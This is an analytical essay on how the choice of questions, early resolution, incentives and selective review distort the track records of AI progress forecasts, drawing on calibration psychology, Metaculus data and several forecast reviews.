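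Selecting questions by their outcomes also distorts the measured error of probability forecasts. If an ideal forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 AI milestones, about 30 of them will happen. A critic who reviews only those 30 will find an average forecast of 30% for events that all occurred. Another critic, who reviews only the 70 milestones that AI missed, will find the forecaster too optimistic about AI every time. Tichy points out that this kind of review also rewards exaggeration. A pundit who predicts a financial crisis every year loses nothing while the economy does well, and can expect interviews and book sales once a crisis comes. Scoring events that happened early while later ones are still pending also selects on outcomes.

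Selection also distorts the measured error when the question writer knows something that the forecaster doesn't. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, describe two expert wine tasters, one of whom offers the other a bottle if he guesses where the grapes grew. The guesser's confidence matches his accuracy on wines in general, but his friend sometimes picks an atypical bottle to test him, so he is right less often than his confidence implies. In AI, a writer might ask whether a benchmark will be solved because they have heard that a lab has privately solved it. Forecasters who say 40% may be making the best use of what they know, but most such questions will resolve "yes".

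A forecaster who knows the question writer's habits can allow for them by treating the question itself as evidence. The wine taster partly does this. Because he knows his friend's habits, he expects to name fewer regions correctly over the long run than his confidence in each guess would imply.

### Why the mix of questions changes the Brier score

Since even a perfect forecaster's Brier score depends on the mix of questions, it helps to separate that part of the score from the part due to the forecaster's mistakes. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

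*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The last term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the part that no forecaster with the same information can avoid.

The part of an expected Brier score that comes from the question's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can avoid, is often much larger than the penalty for giving the wrong probability. Someone who says 60% when the true probability is 50% can expect a score of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, where 0.01 is the penalty. Someone who says 80% when the true probability is 95% makes a bigger mistake but can expect a lower, and so better, score of 0.0475 + 0.0225 = 0.07. A forecaster who always gives the true probability can expect an average of 0.088 on 80 questions at 95% and 20 at 50%, but about 0.21 on 20 questions at 95% and 80 at 50%.

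Question-writing guides imply that writers should put each threshold near their own best guess. Writers who do this fill their sets with questions whose probability is close to 50%. Such questions push everyone's Brier score towards 0.25, and a reader may mistake the difficulty of the questions for the forecasters' lack of skill.

Metaculus staff used this argument to defend the site's record. The Community Prediction had scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, and a critic had called performance on such questions near chance. A perfect forecaster would expect a worse score than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between about 30% and 70%. The staff also ran a simulation in which each question resolved "yes" with a probability equal to its average Community Prediction, which made the Prediction perfectly calibrated by design. It still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter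 of the time. The real score is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a fair amount of error, and the staff did not claim otherwise.

Comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened avoids this problem. For an ideal forecaster, the expected difference between the two is zero on any mix of easy and hard questions, as long as the question writer chose them using only information the forecaster also had.

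### Hand-picked questions and overconfidence

Psychologists argued about the same problem in the 1990s, when they debated whether people are overconfident about their own knowledge. In the standard experiment, participants choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then say how sure they are, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Many studies had found overconfidence, and many researchers blamed faults in reasoning, such as looking only for evidence that supports one's answer.

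Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed overconfidence on quizzes to the way the questions were chosen. A quiz might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but it would hardly ask the same about Berlin and Rome. People usually answer such questions by relying on clues. To decide which of two German cities is larger, for example, they might consider whether only one has a football team in the top division. In West Germany in 1988–89, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who relies on this clue and claims to be 91% sure will be well calibrated on such pairs drawn at random, but will appear overconfident if the quiz writer prefers surprising answers and so picks more of the exceptions.

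To test the idea, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. A second experiment used 97 new students and the 210 possible pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities.

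*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) later reviewed results from 95 groups of participants who had answered hand-picked questions and 35 groups who had answered randomly sampled ones. The table shows the average confidence, the percentage of correct answers and the difference between them.

| | Hand-picked questions | Randomly sampled questions |
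|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, first experiment | 66.7% sure, 52.9% correct: +13.8 | 70.8% sure, 71.7% correct: −0.9 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, second experiment | 71.6% sure, 56.2% correct: +15.4 | 78.1% sure, 75.3% correct: +2.8 |
| Juslin and colleagues, averages across studies | 73% sure, 64% correct: +9 | 73% sure, 72% correct: +1 |

In the review, people were equally confident on hand-picked and random questions but were right less often on the hand-picked ones. This is expected if they judge each question by clues that usually work and don't notice that someone has picked the exceptions. Juslin and colleagues counted a sample as random only if the researchers had explicitly defined a population and drawn from it by chance. Some of the hand-picked sets may therefore have been unbiased, in which case the gap between truly selected and random questions is even wider than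 8 points. They also mention a 1994 study by Juslin in which overconfidence was close to zero on representative questions that people answered correctly 70% to 80% of the time.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the randomly chosen questions were easier. In the first German experiment, students got 72% of the city pairs right but only 53% of the quiz questions, and psychologists already knew that overconfidence grows with difficulty. Griffin and Tversky asked about American states and found overconfidence on all three topics. Participants were right 68% of the time about which state had more people, 51% about which had the higher voting rate, and 49% about levels of education. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, cite these results as proof that random sampling alone does not remove overconfidence.

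Gigerenzer and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. From their 300 city pairs, they picked 50 that were as hard as the quiz questions, and the students were just as overconfident on these as on the quiz. This shows that the topic of cities did not itself prevent overconfidence. But it does not separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because the researchers measured a question's difficulty by how often the students had got it wrong. Choosing questions this way is selection on outcomes, which would make even a perfectly calibrated respondent look overconfident.

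In a better comparison from the review, Juslin and colleagues matched hard random samples of questions with hand-picked samples on which people did equally well, getting about 65% right. Overconfidence was 5 points on the random questions and 10 on the hand-picked ones. Difficulty therefore explains some of the original gap, but a sizeable difference remains when difficulty is equal.

The reviewers also argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is arithmetic. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so a group that gets half its answers right can look overconfident or perfectly calibrated, but never underconfident. The percentage of correct answers is also used to calculate both difficulty and overconfidence, so a sample that happens to contain many questions people get wrong will look hard and make its participants look overconfident. In 17 random samples from the reviewers'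 own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point drop in the percentage of correct answers. After they corrected for both problems, it rose by only 2 points, which could have been chance. They advise caution about this figure because each correction depends on its own assumptions. The evidence for a selection effect is strong, but it is still uncertain how much overconfidence remains on hard, randomly sampled questions.

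Predictions of future events most resemble AI forecasting, because nobody can pick them for their surprising answers. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people were less overconfident about upcoming basketball games than about general knowledge, although they got fewer of the games right. Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as support for their theory, noting that one could select such predictions for accuracy "only with clairvoyance".

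But an early draft of Tversky's paper with Griffin, included in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), points the other way. To avoid biased selection, the two researchers chose 12 events that would be settled within two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would avoid defeat in their next two games. The 111 students who predicted them were 77% confident on average and 62% correct, a gap of 15 points, which is as large as the one on the German quiz questions. This result is less reliable than the number of students suggests, because there were only 12 outcomes. If nearly everyone predicts the same outcome for each event, two upsets are enough to lower the group's accuracy by about 17 points. The researchers also picked the events themselves instead of drawing them from a list. Still, the study shows that choosing future events doesn't guarantee good calibration.

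### Sampling AI milestones without a list

Psychological research supports the claim that the choice of questions affects measured error. In one experiment, the same students looked badly overconfident on one set of questions and well calibrated on another. A measured bias therefore depends on both the forecasters and the questions, and should not be read as a fixed trait of the forecasters. Warnings and incentives did not remove the bias. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the students in their first experiment about overconfidence, with no detectable effect on their confidence, and offering a prize for the best performance raised overconfidence slightly.

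Hand-picked quizzes push the results towards overconfidence because trick questions make people wrong more often. The direction of this bias does not carry over to AI, where a surprising milestone can arrive much earlier or much later than people expected, and question writers drawn to surprises could fill a record with either kind. Unlike quiz writers, they also do not know the answers when they choose the questions.

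Random sampling is also harder to apply to AI forecasts. Drawing cities at random required a complete list of 65 cities, but nobody has a complete list of possible AI milestones. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that the idea of a representative set of questions was clear even for ordinary subjects such as politics or baseball. For AI, one could list all the benchmarks published in a given year, or all the tasks that make up existing jobs. A random sample from either list would give a fair estimate of forecasters' errors on that list, but the two estimates might differ widely, and neither list includes changes that have no name yet.

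One can sometimes sample without a list. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe how the psychologist Egon Brunswik studied vision in everyday life by interrupting a person during her day and asking what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Brunswik admitted that the resulting situations might not represent life perfectly, but considered them far more varied than anything in a laboratory. Researchers could similarly interrupt officials or managers at random times and ask what they most need to know about AI. This would reduce the influence of professional question writers, but would still miss developments that nobody has noticed.

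Another possible safeguard comes from Gigerenzer and colleagues, who asked the students in their first experiment after every 50 questions how many they had answered correctly. On the quiz, the students' estimates were only about one answer too low on average, even though they were far too confident in their individual answers. On the random city pairs, their estimates were about 8 to 10 too low. They seem to have learned from past quizzes how many answers they usually get right, and to have assumed that the city questions were just as tricky. AI forecasters may have a similar sense of how their questions tend to resolve. Asking them to estimate both the probability of each of 20 milestones and how many of the 20 will happen would show whether the probabilities agree with the count.

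Even a perfect random sample of AI milestones would have a problem that the city questions did not, because the milestones depend on shared causes such as investment, computing power and new training methods. If one of these improves unexpectedly fast, many milestones will arrive early, and even an ideal forecaster will underestimate progress on most of the questions that resolve in that period. A hundred questions about the same two years may therefore provide little more evidence of a lasting bias than ten would.

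## Which questions get scored and which forecasts get reviewed

Even a well-chosen set of questions can produce a misleading record if people score the forecasts before all the questions have resolved, or if reviewers look only at the forecasts that caught their attention.

### Early answers

For most AI milestones, a "yes" can come on any day, but a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Imagine 100 independent milestones, each with a median wait of 10 years and the same chance of happening in every year until it does. That chance is about 6.7%. A forecaster correctly gives 10 years as the median wait for each one. After t years, about 100 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)) of the milestones will have happened:

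| Years since the forecast | Milestones that have happened | Of these, earlier than the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 13 (100%) |
| 5 | 29 | 29 (100%) |
| 10 | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| 20 | 75 | 50 (67%) |
| 40 | 94 | 50 (53%) |

The 13 milestones reached after two years all came earlier than forecast, by about nine years on average, even though the forecasts were perfect. The 87 pending milestones would balance them, but nobody knows their dates yet. A reviewer can avoid this error by checking how many of the 100 milestones have happened. The forecaster gave each a 13% chance of happening within two years, and 13 did.

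*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) named this distortion and simulated it with 100,000 random events. Each event had its own bell curve of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. A perfect forecaster, who knew the curves but not the outcomes, stated the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then measured the forecaster's calibration at ten moments, using only the events whose outcome was known by then. At the first nine, these events had happened more often than the forecaster's probabilities implied. The probabilities matched the frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

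The same thing happens with real forecasts. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no Metaculus questions. Only 35 of the questions, or 1.7%, had deadlines after the data were collected. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. These questions already had answers because all 35 events had happened. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

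That small shift came from a very small share of the questions, and it could be much larger in a set with more distant deadlines. Suppose forecasters give 40% to every question, and 32 of the 80 questions that are due resolve "yes", as forecast. If a reviewer adds 20 questions that resolved "yes" ahead of their deadlines, 52 of the 100 questions have resolved "yes", and the forecasts look 12 points too low.

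To correct the bias, Lehmann proposes dropping every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its answer is known. Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias. But under Lehmann's rule, a reviewer could have to ignore an early answer to a long-range question for decades. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), for example, is due to resolve in 2070. Lehmann prefers to collect a probability for every possible date, because anyone can then score the part of the forecast that is already due. The 17 people who answered the Metaculus question gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. A reviewer can score that figure in January 2030, whether or not AI has met the question's conditions.

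The surprisingly-early bias makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress when the questions are about milestones, but overestimate it when the questions are about events that would slow AI down, such as a ban on large training runs. The first bans to enter the record would be the ones that came earlier than forecast, so forecasters would seem to have expected too few obstacles.

### Earlier rewards

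Questions that can resolve early also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Metaculus awards points soon after an answer is known, so a forecaster who is right about an early "yes" gets them sooner than one who is right about a "no". Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives anyone who prefers earlier rewards a reason to report a higher probability than they believe.

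Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of happening this year and a 20% chance of happening next year, when the question closes. The honest forecast is 40%. The forecaster values a reward this year at 1 + *r* times the same reward next year. If the reward depends on the Brier score, the most attractive answer is

(*p* + *p*₁*r*) / (1 + *p*₁*r*),

where *p* is the probability that the milestone happens by the deadline and *p*₁ is the probability that it happens in the first year. With *r* = 0.5, the answer is 45%. With *r* = 0, it is the honest 40%.

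To see whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, to 798 about events that could happen early. They used only questions whose deadlines had passed, which kept out the surprisingly-early bias. They compared how well each of 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of question, weighting the forecasts to balance the topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, their fitted model implies an average forecast of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could happen early. Among events that could happen early, those that happened 70% of the time had an average forecast of 79%.

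A reviewer can remove the surprisingly-early bias by changing which forecasts to count, but not this one, because the forecasts themselves are too high and stay too high after every deadline has passed. A reviewer could keep only questions with fixed dates, but this would throw out most questions about whether AI will reach a milestone by some year. Correcting the forecasts afterwards would require knowing how far people had shifted them. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to hand out all rewards on a fixed date, although they point out that someone who is right early will still be admired early.

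The two biases distort a record of AI milestones in opposite directions. Scoring early answers makes forecasts look too low, while impatience makes them too high. In an unfiltered record, each bias can partly hide the other.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Only 2% to 3% of the forecasts were about AI, and half looked no more than 118 days ahead, whereas Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to grow with the time horizon. The cause is also uncertain. Forecasts were too low on a few questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which Hoga and Lehmann take as a sign that incentives are responsible. This pattern is evidence against a simple habit of saying "yes" too readily, but people who sincerely expect change to come too soon would make the same errors on both kinds of question.

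### The 2054 mathematics forecast

Todd reports that the December 2024 survey presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous mathematics problem. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years after the survey, making this forecast one of the largest misses in the AI record.

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists the item from the wave a year earlier as "solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem". AI Impacts changes its items little between waves. In 2023 it asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. The researchers were therefore forecasting when AI would have the ability, and a proof shows only that AI had it by that date.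 This test doesn't depend on a journal or on the Clay Institute's prize rules. The listed wording leaves open how much human guidance is allowed, and Alpöge worked with the AI on the Riemann proof.

The year 2054 is when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which does not mean that half of the researchers expected a later date. In 2023, AI Impacts showed each respondent only four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. Respondents gave either years for three fixed probabilities or probabilities for three fixed years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

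The median also doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to an early solution. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, a median wait of 29 years would imply a chance of about 5% in the first two years. Even an ideal forecaster would see about one in twenty such events happen that early. The survey's actual curve could give a higher or lower probability for those two years, and the outcome should be compared with that probability.

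The miss is still unlikely to be bad luck, since AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, according to Todd. The researchers seem to have badly misjudged how quickly AI would become good at research mathematics.

They may or may not have made the same mistake about other abilities. In 2023, researchers gave 35 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within 10 years. The famous mathematics problems had the longest forecast, at 27 years, so AI could beat that forecast by more years than any other. A task that people expect in three years can come at most three years early, but it can come any number of years late. A reviewer who starts from the largest error in years will therefore tend to find an underestimate of AI progress.

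To generalise from the survey, we would need the probability researchers gave to each task being feasible by the end of 2026, and a judgement of whether it was. The tasks whose median dates have already passed matter most. If researchers gave ten tasks an even chance by 2026 and labs could do only three of them, the researchers overestimated progress on those ten, however wrong they were about mathematics. They also expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and a proof about prime numbers is little evidence for or against that forecast.

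Other forecasts of much the same milestone would leave a different impression:

- Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a prize problem by 2040.
- In late 2024, about when AI Impacts was running its survey, 225 people answered Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, and their combined forecast was 40%. They didn't have to say when.
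- Two Metaculus users, clearthis and Caracoa, in *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*, set a deadline that passed before AI had solved any of the problems. Every forecast above zero on their question was too high.

Someone who scored only the question with the 2025 deadline would conclude that forecasters had overestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but scoring only the survey item would lead to the opposite conclusion.

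### Questions without a clean answer

Some questions pass their deadline without a usable answer. One is the AI Digest survey's question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that the survey asked whether ratings would rise above those of OpenAI's o1-preview model. OpenAI then dropped the persuasion category, so predictions of a higher score could no longer be judged right or wrong, even if the models did become more persuasive.

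A real event can also closely resemble the one in a question without counting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of when a government would restrict the release of an advanced AI system. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The question stayed open because it required a restriction on a system's release, and Anthropic had already released both models. If no government meets the exact condition, forecasters who correctly expected this kind of intervention will get poor scores.

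Asking a person or panel for a verdict avoids some of these gaps but can change what is being forecast. For LEAP's three scenarios, panelists forecast how the panel would later vote. *Introducing LEAP* reported the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and a reader rightly objected that this misreported the question. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Scoring that answer in 2030 will measure how well panelists predicted one another's opinions, which is at best indirect evidence about their forecasts of AI.

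Question writers sometimes abandon their own questions, as the LEAP organisers did with the one about AI in school lessons. An answer can also change after people start using it. When Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* came out, the best recorded score on OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, was 66.3%, and the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

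These losses can bias a track record if they are related to forecasters' errors, and answered questions probably do differ from unanswered ones. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range ones with plenty of data, on which AI has an advantage, while longer-range questions that need more judgement are still pending. Good Judgment has an interest in that conclusion because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but in any new set of questions, the short-range ones will resolve first.

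A reviewer can calculate how much the missing answers might matter. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 milestones a 50% chance. Nine happen, seven do not, and the question writers cancel the other four questions. Among the 16 with answers, 56% happened, so the forecasters seem to have underestimated progress slightly. But the share for all 20 would be 45% if all four cancelled questions would have resolved "no", and 65% if all four would have resolved "yes", so the forecasts could have been too high or too low. If the average forecast had been 30%, it would have been too low whatever the missing answers were.

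### Whose forecasts reviewers collect

Reviewers select again when they choose which past forecasts to look up. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and Todd's October 2026 review reached verdicts that seem contradictory.

| | AI Forecast Ledger | Todd |
|---|---|---|
| Whose forecasts | Prominent individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Sam Altman | Superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders, the "AI 2027" team and Todd himself |
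| Which claims | 11 of the "loudest" public predictions | Benchmarks, company revenue, AI use at work, mathematics and economic effects |
| How graded | Hit or miss by a target date | How far reality was ahead or behind |
| Result | 1 hit and 4 misses, with 6 still open on 4 September 2026 | Almost everyone underestimated progress |

The Ledger's only hit is the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses are the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

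The two reviews agree more than their headlines suggest. Three of the Ledger's four misses came from heads of AI companies, the only group Todd found too optimistic. Todd estimates that what these leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Hit-or-miss scoring treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that is off by decades.

The order in which predictions fall due also lowers the Ledger's hit rate. When several people predict when human-level AI will arrive, the predictions with the earliest dates are graded first, and every one graded before it arrives is a miss. The Ledger already marks Musk's prediction for 2025 as wrong. It still lists as pending Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away and Demis Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years. If such a system arrives in 2027, LeCun's prediction will have been off by far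 more than Musk's, even though Musk's was marked wrong first.

Todd's review has a slight tilt the other way, because Todd graded it in October and several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July, so that forecast was already too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies looked too high, but it still had about ten weeks to come true. Because so little of the year was left, the early grading can explain only a small part of the pattern. The review also includes cases that do not fit its headline. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the "AI 2027" scenario.

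Reviewers also choose how to grade predictions that were made without grading criteria. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger graded this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and cited an increase in their number from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which is what he predicted. The olympiad entry has a similar problem. It comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and winning the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected the medal, because a person can sensibly bet on an unlikely event if the odds are good enough.

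Another collection, the AI Prophecy Index (2025), follows 22 predictions by Carl Shulman, 22 by Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by Ajeya Cotra. All three are known for their work on how soon and how fast AI might transform the world, so the results will mostly reflect how accurate that outlook proves. This kind of choice affects the AI Digest survey less, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and made them all due at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the survey's median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

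### The forecaster's dilemma

Public interest in old forecasts tends to rise after a dramatic event. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists who had not warned the public, although Italy's supreme court later acquitted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. When forecasts are reviewed this way, honest forecasters risk their reputations and those who exaggerate benefit, like the pundit who predicts a crisis every year.

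They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. The perfect forecaster reported the known part. A second forecaster always said zero, the long-run average. A third, whom they called the extremist, always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives the average error size, first for all outcomes and then for roughly the highest 5%.

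| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the least accurate of the three over all outcomes, but the most accurate on the highest ones. Luck usually contributes a lot to very high outcomes. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2.1, the known part averages only 0.7, so the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low. The extremist forecasts 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high.

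Suppose a forecaster believes that a startling AI breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening this year, and that people are four times as likely to look up the forecast if it does. A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score among the forecasts that people look up would be tempted to report (4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 50%, rather than the 20% they believe. Hoga and Lehmann note that impatience has the same structure. In both cases some outcomes count for more than others, either because they get more public attention or because the forecaster cares more about early rewards.

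Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules for people who care most about extreme events. One such rule scores the whole probability distribution but gives more weight to high thresholds. A reviewer of AI forecasts could decide in advance to focus on the chance that AI doubles economic growth, then score every forecast of it, including those for years when growth stays normal. Forecasters who exaggerated that chance would then lose points in the normal years.

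In AI, the dilemma can favour either enthusiasts or sceptics, depending on whether people review old forecasts after a breakthrough or after a disappointing product. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about this, but ranking the two as forecasters would require checking their other predictions, including those nobody has had a reason to look up.

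Todd is equally strict about his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off", but one event can't show that a probability was badly wrong. His misses on two LEAP benchmarks are better evidence that he underestimated the pace of progress, because the organisers chose those questions before anyone knew the answers.

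## What the record shows for different kinds of question

Scoring every resolved question in a fixed set keeps one famous miss from dominating the result. Reviewers have done this for several sets of AI questions since 2021, and they disagree about whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. Sorting the questions by kind removes much of the disagreement. Most questions in the reviews published before 2025 resolved before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or soon after it, so those reviews describe an earlier period.

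### Three question formats on Metaculus

In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon went through all 259 AI questions on Metaculus and sorted the resolved ones by format. For each question, Dillon used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through its open period, because late forecasts often drift to 1% or 99% once the answer is nearly certain.

Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether some development would happen by a date less than a year away. The forecasters gave these developments an average chance of 43%, which amounts to 17.5 expected events, but only 11 (27%) happened, so they overestimated progress. If all the probabilities had been right and the events independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. This error doesn't show up in the Brier score, which was 0.2027, because the expected score for perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same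 probabilities was almost the same, at 0.2032.

The 2.5% figure overstates the strength of the evidence because AI developments share causes and tend to arrive or fail together. When Dillon repeated the calculation with the 25th percentile of the forecasters' probabilities, which added up to 13.7 events, the chance of 11 or fewer rose to 25%. Some of the "no" answers had little to do with the limits of AI. In one case nobody seemed to have tried the task, and in another a system met the technical requirements but its makers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the rules required.

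Of the 16 numerical questions with a clear bearing on the pace or safety of AI, eight had outcomes on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other. But 14 of the outcomes fell outside the middle half of the forecast distribution. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, about eight would fall outside, and 14 or more would do so only about once in 500 tries. Forecasters were far too confident on those 14 questions, though not consistently wrong in one direction. The two outcomes that fell inside were both counts of published papers, which mostly follow a steady trend.

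Another 41 questions asked when something would happen. Only seven had resolved, six before the median forecast and five of those before the 25th percentile. Taken alone, these results suggest that forecasters badly underestimated progress, but the surprisingly-early bias would produce the same pattern. Dillon therefore checked how many of the 41 questions forecasters had expected to resolve by then. The third column gives the range implied by their probabilities.

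| Chance of an answer by mid-2021 | Questions | Answers expected | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven answers is near the bottom of the expected range. On the 11 questions with at least a 25% chance, forecasters expected between 5.75 and 8.5 answers and got four. Counting the pending questions therefore turns an apparent underestimate into a slight overestimate. There may be no error, since commenters thought one of the unanswered questions should already have resolved.

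Dillon considered the overall result weak evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too soon, and a later review for Open Philanthropy called it inconclusive. Dillon's three comparisons covered only 64 resolved questions, so missing answers could have changed any of them. The person who wrote many of the overdue questions told Dillon that up to 40 of them would soon be resolved, but 18 months later this had not happened.

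In 2023, Metaculus staff scored forecasts on a later set of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer. They combined the site's forecasts in two ways and compared each result with an uninformed forecast, which gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads probability evenly over the allowed range on the others. Lower scores are better.

| | Yes-or-no questions | Numbers and dates |
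|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Someone who knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the combined forecast further from 50%. This helped on the yes-or-no questions and hurt slightly on the others, where the site's worst forecasts were already overconfident.

The claim that the site's AI forecasts were near chance relied on a Brier score of 0.237, which the staff traced to a small subset of the AI questions. On the full set, the Community Prediction improved on the know-nothing score by 17% for yes-or-no questions and by 44% for numbers and dates. The 44% depends on the ranges that question writers chose, because a needlessly wide range makes the know-nothing forecast easy to beat. Writers don't seem to have set many such ranges. The actual know-nothing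 score was 0.172, close to the score of about 0.167 expected if true values were scattered evenly across the ranges. It would have been much lower if the values were bunched in the middle of overly wide ranges.

Even so, forecasters did less well on AI than on other topics. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reports a comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. Metaculus staff suspect that AI questions are harder than most. Neither comparison measures the direction of the errors, and the staff referred readers to Dillon's work for that.

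### A tournament in which the errors cancelled out

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in Open Philanthropy's 2019 tournament had resolved unambiguously. Prieto, who reviewed the results for Open Philanthropy, took the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed and found where the true value fell in the forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions where a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale. If forecasts are unbiased, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

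Across all 69 questions, the positions of the outcomes within the forecast distributions did not differ significantly from an even spread in a standard statistical test. But when Prieto looked at the four categories separately, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but the error was small enough to be due to chance.

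The difference between benchmark questions and the other categories is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average position on benchmark questions did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the interval for economic questions by only two percentage points. A regression also found a significant difference between benchmarks and each other category.

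The overall lack of bias therefore depends on the mix of questions. If Open Philanthropy had commissioned only the benchmark questions, the same forecasters would have a record of underestimating AI.

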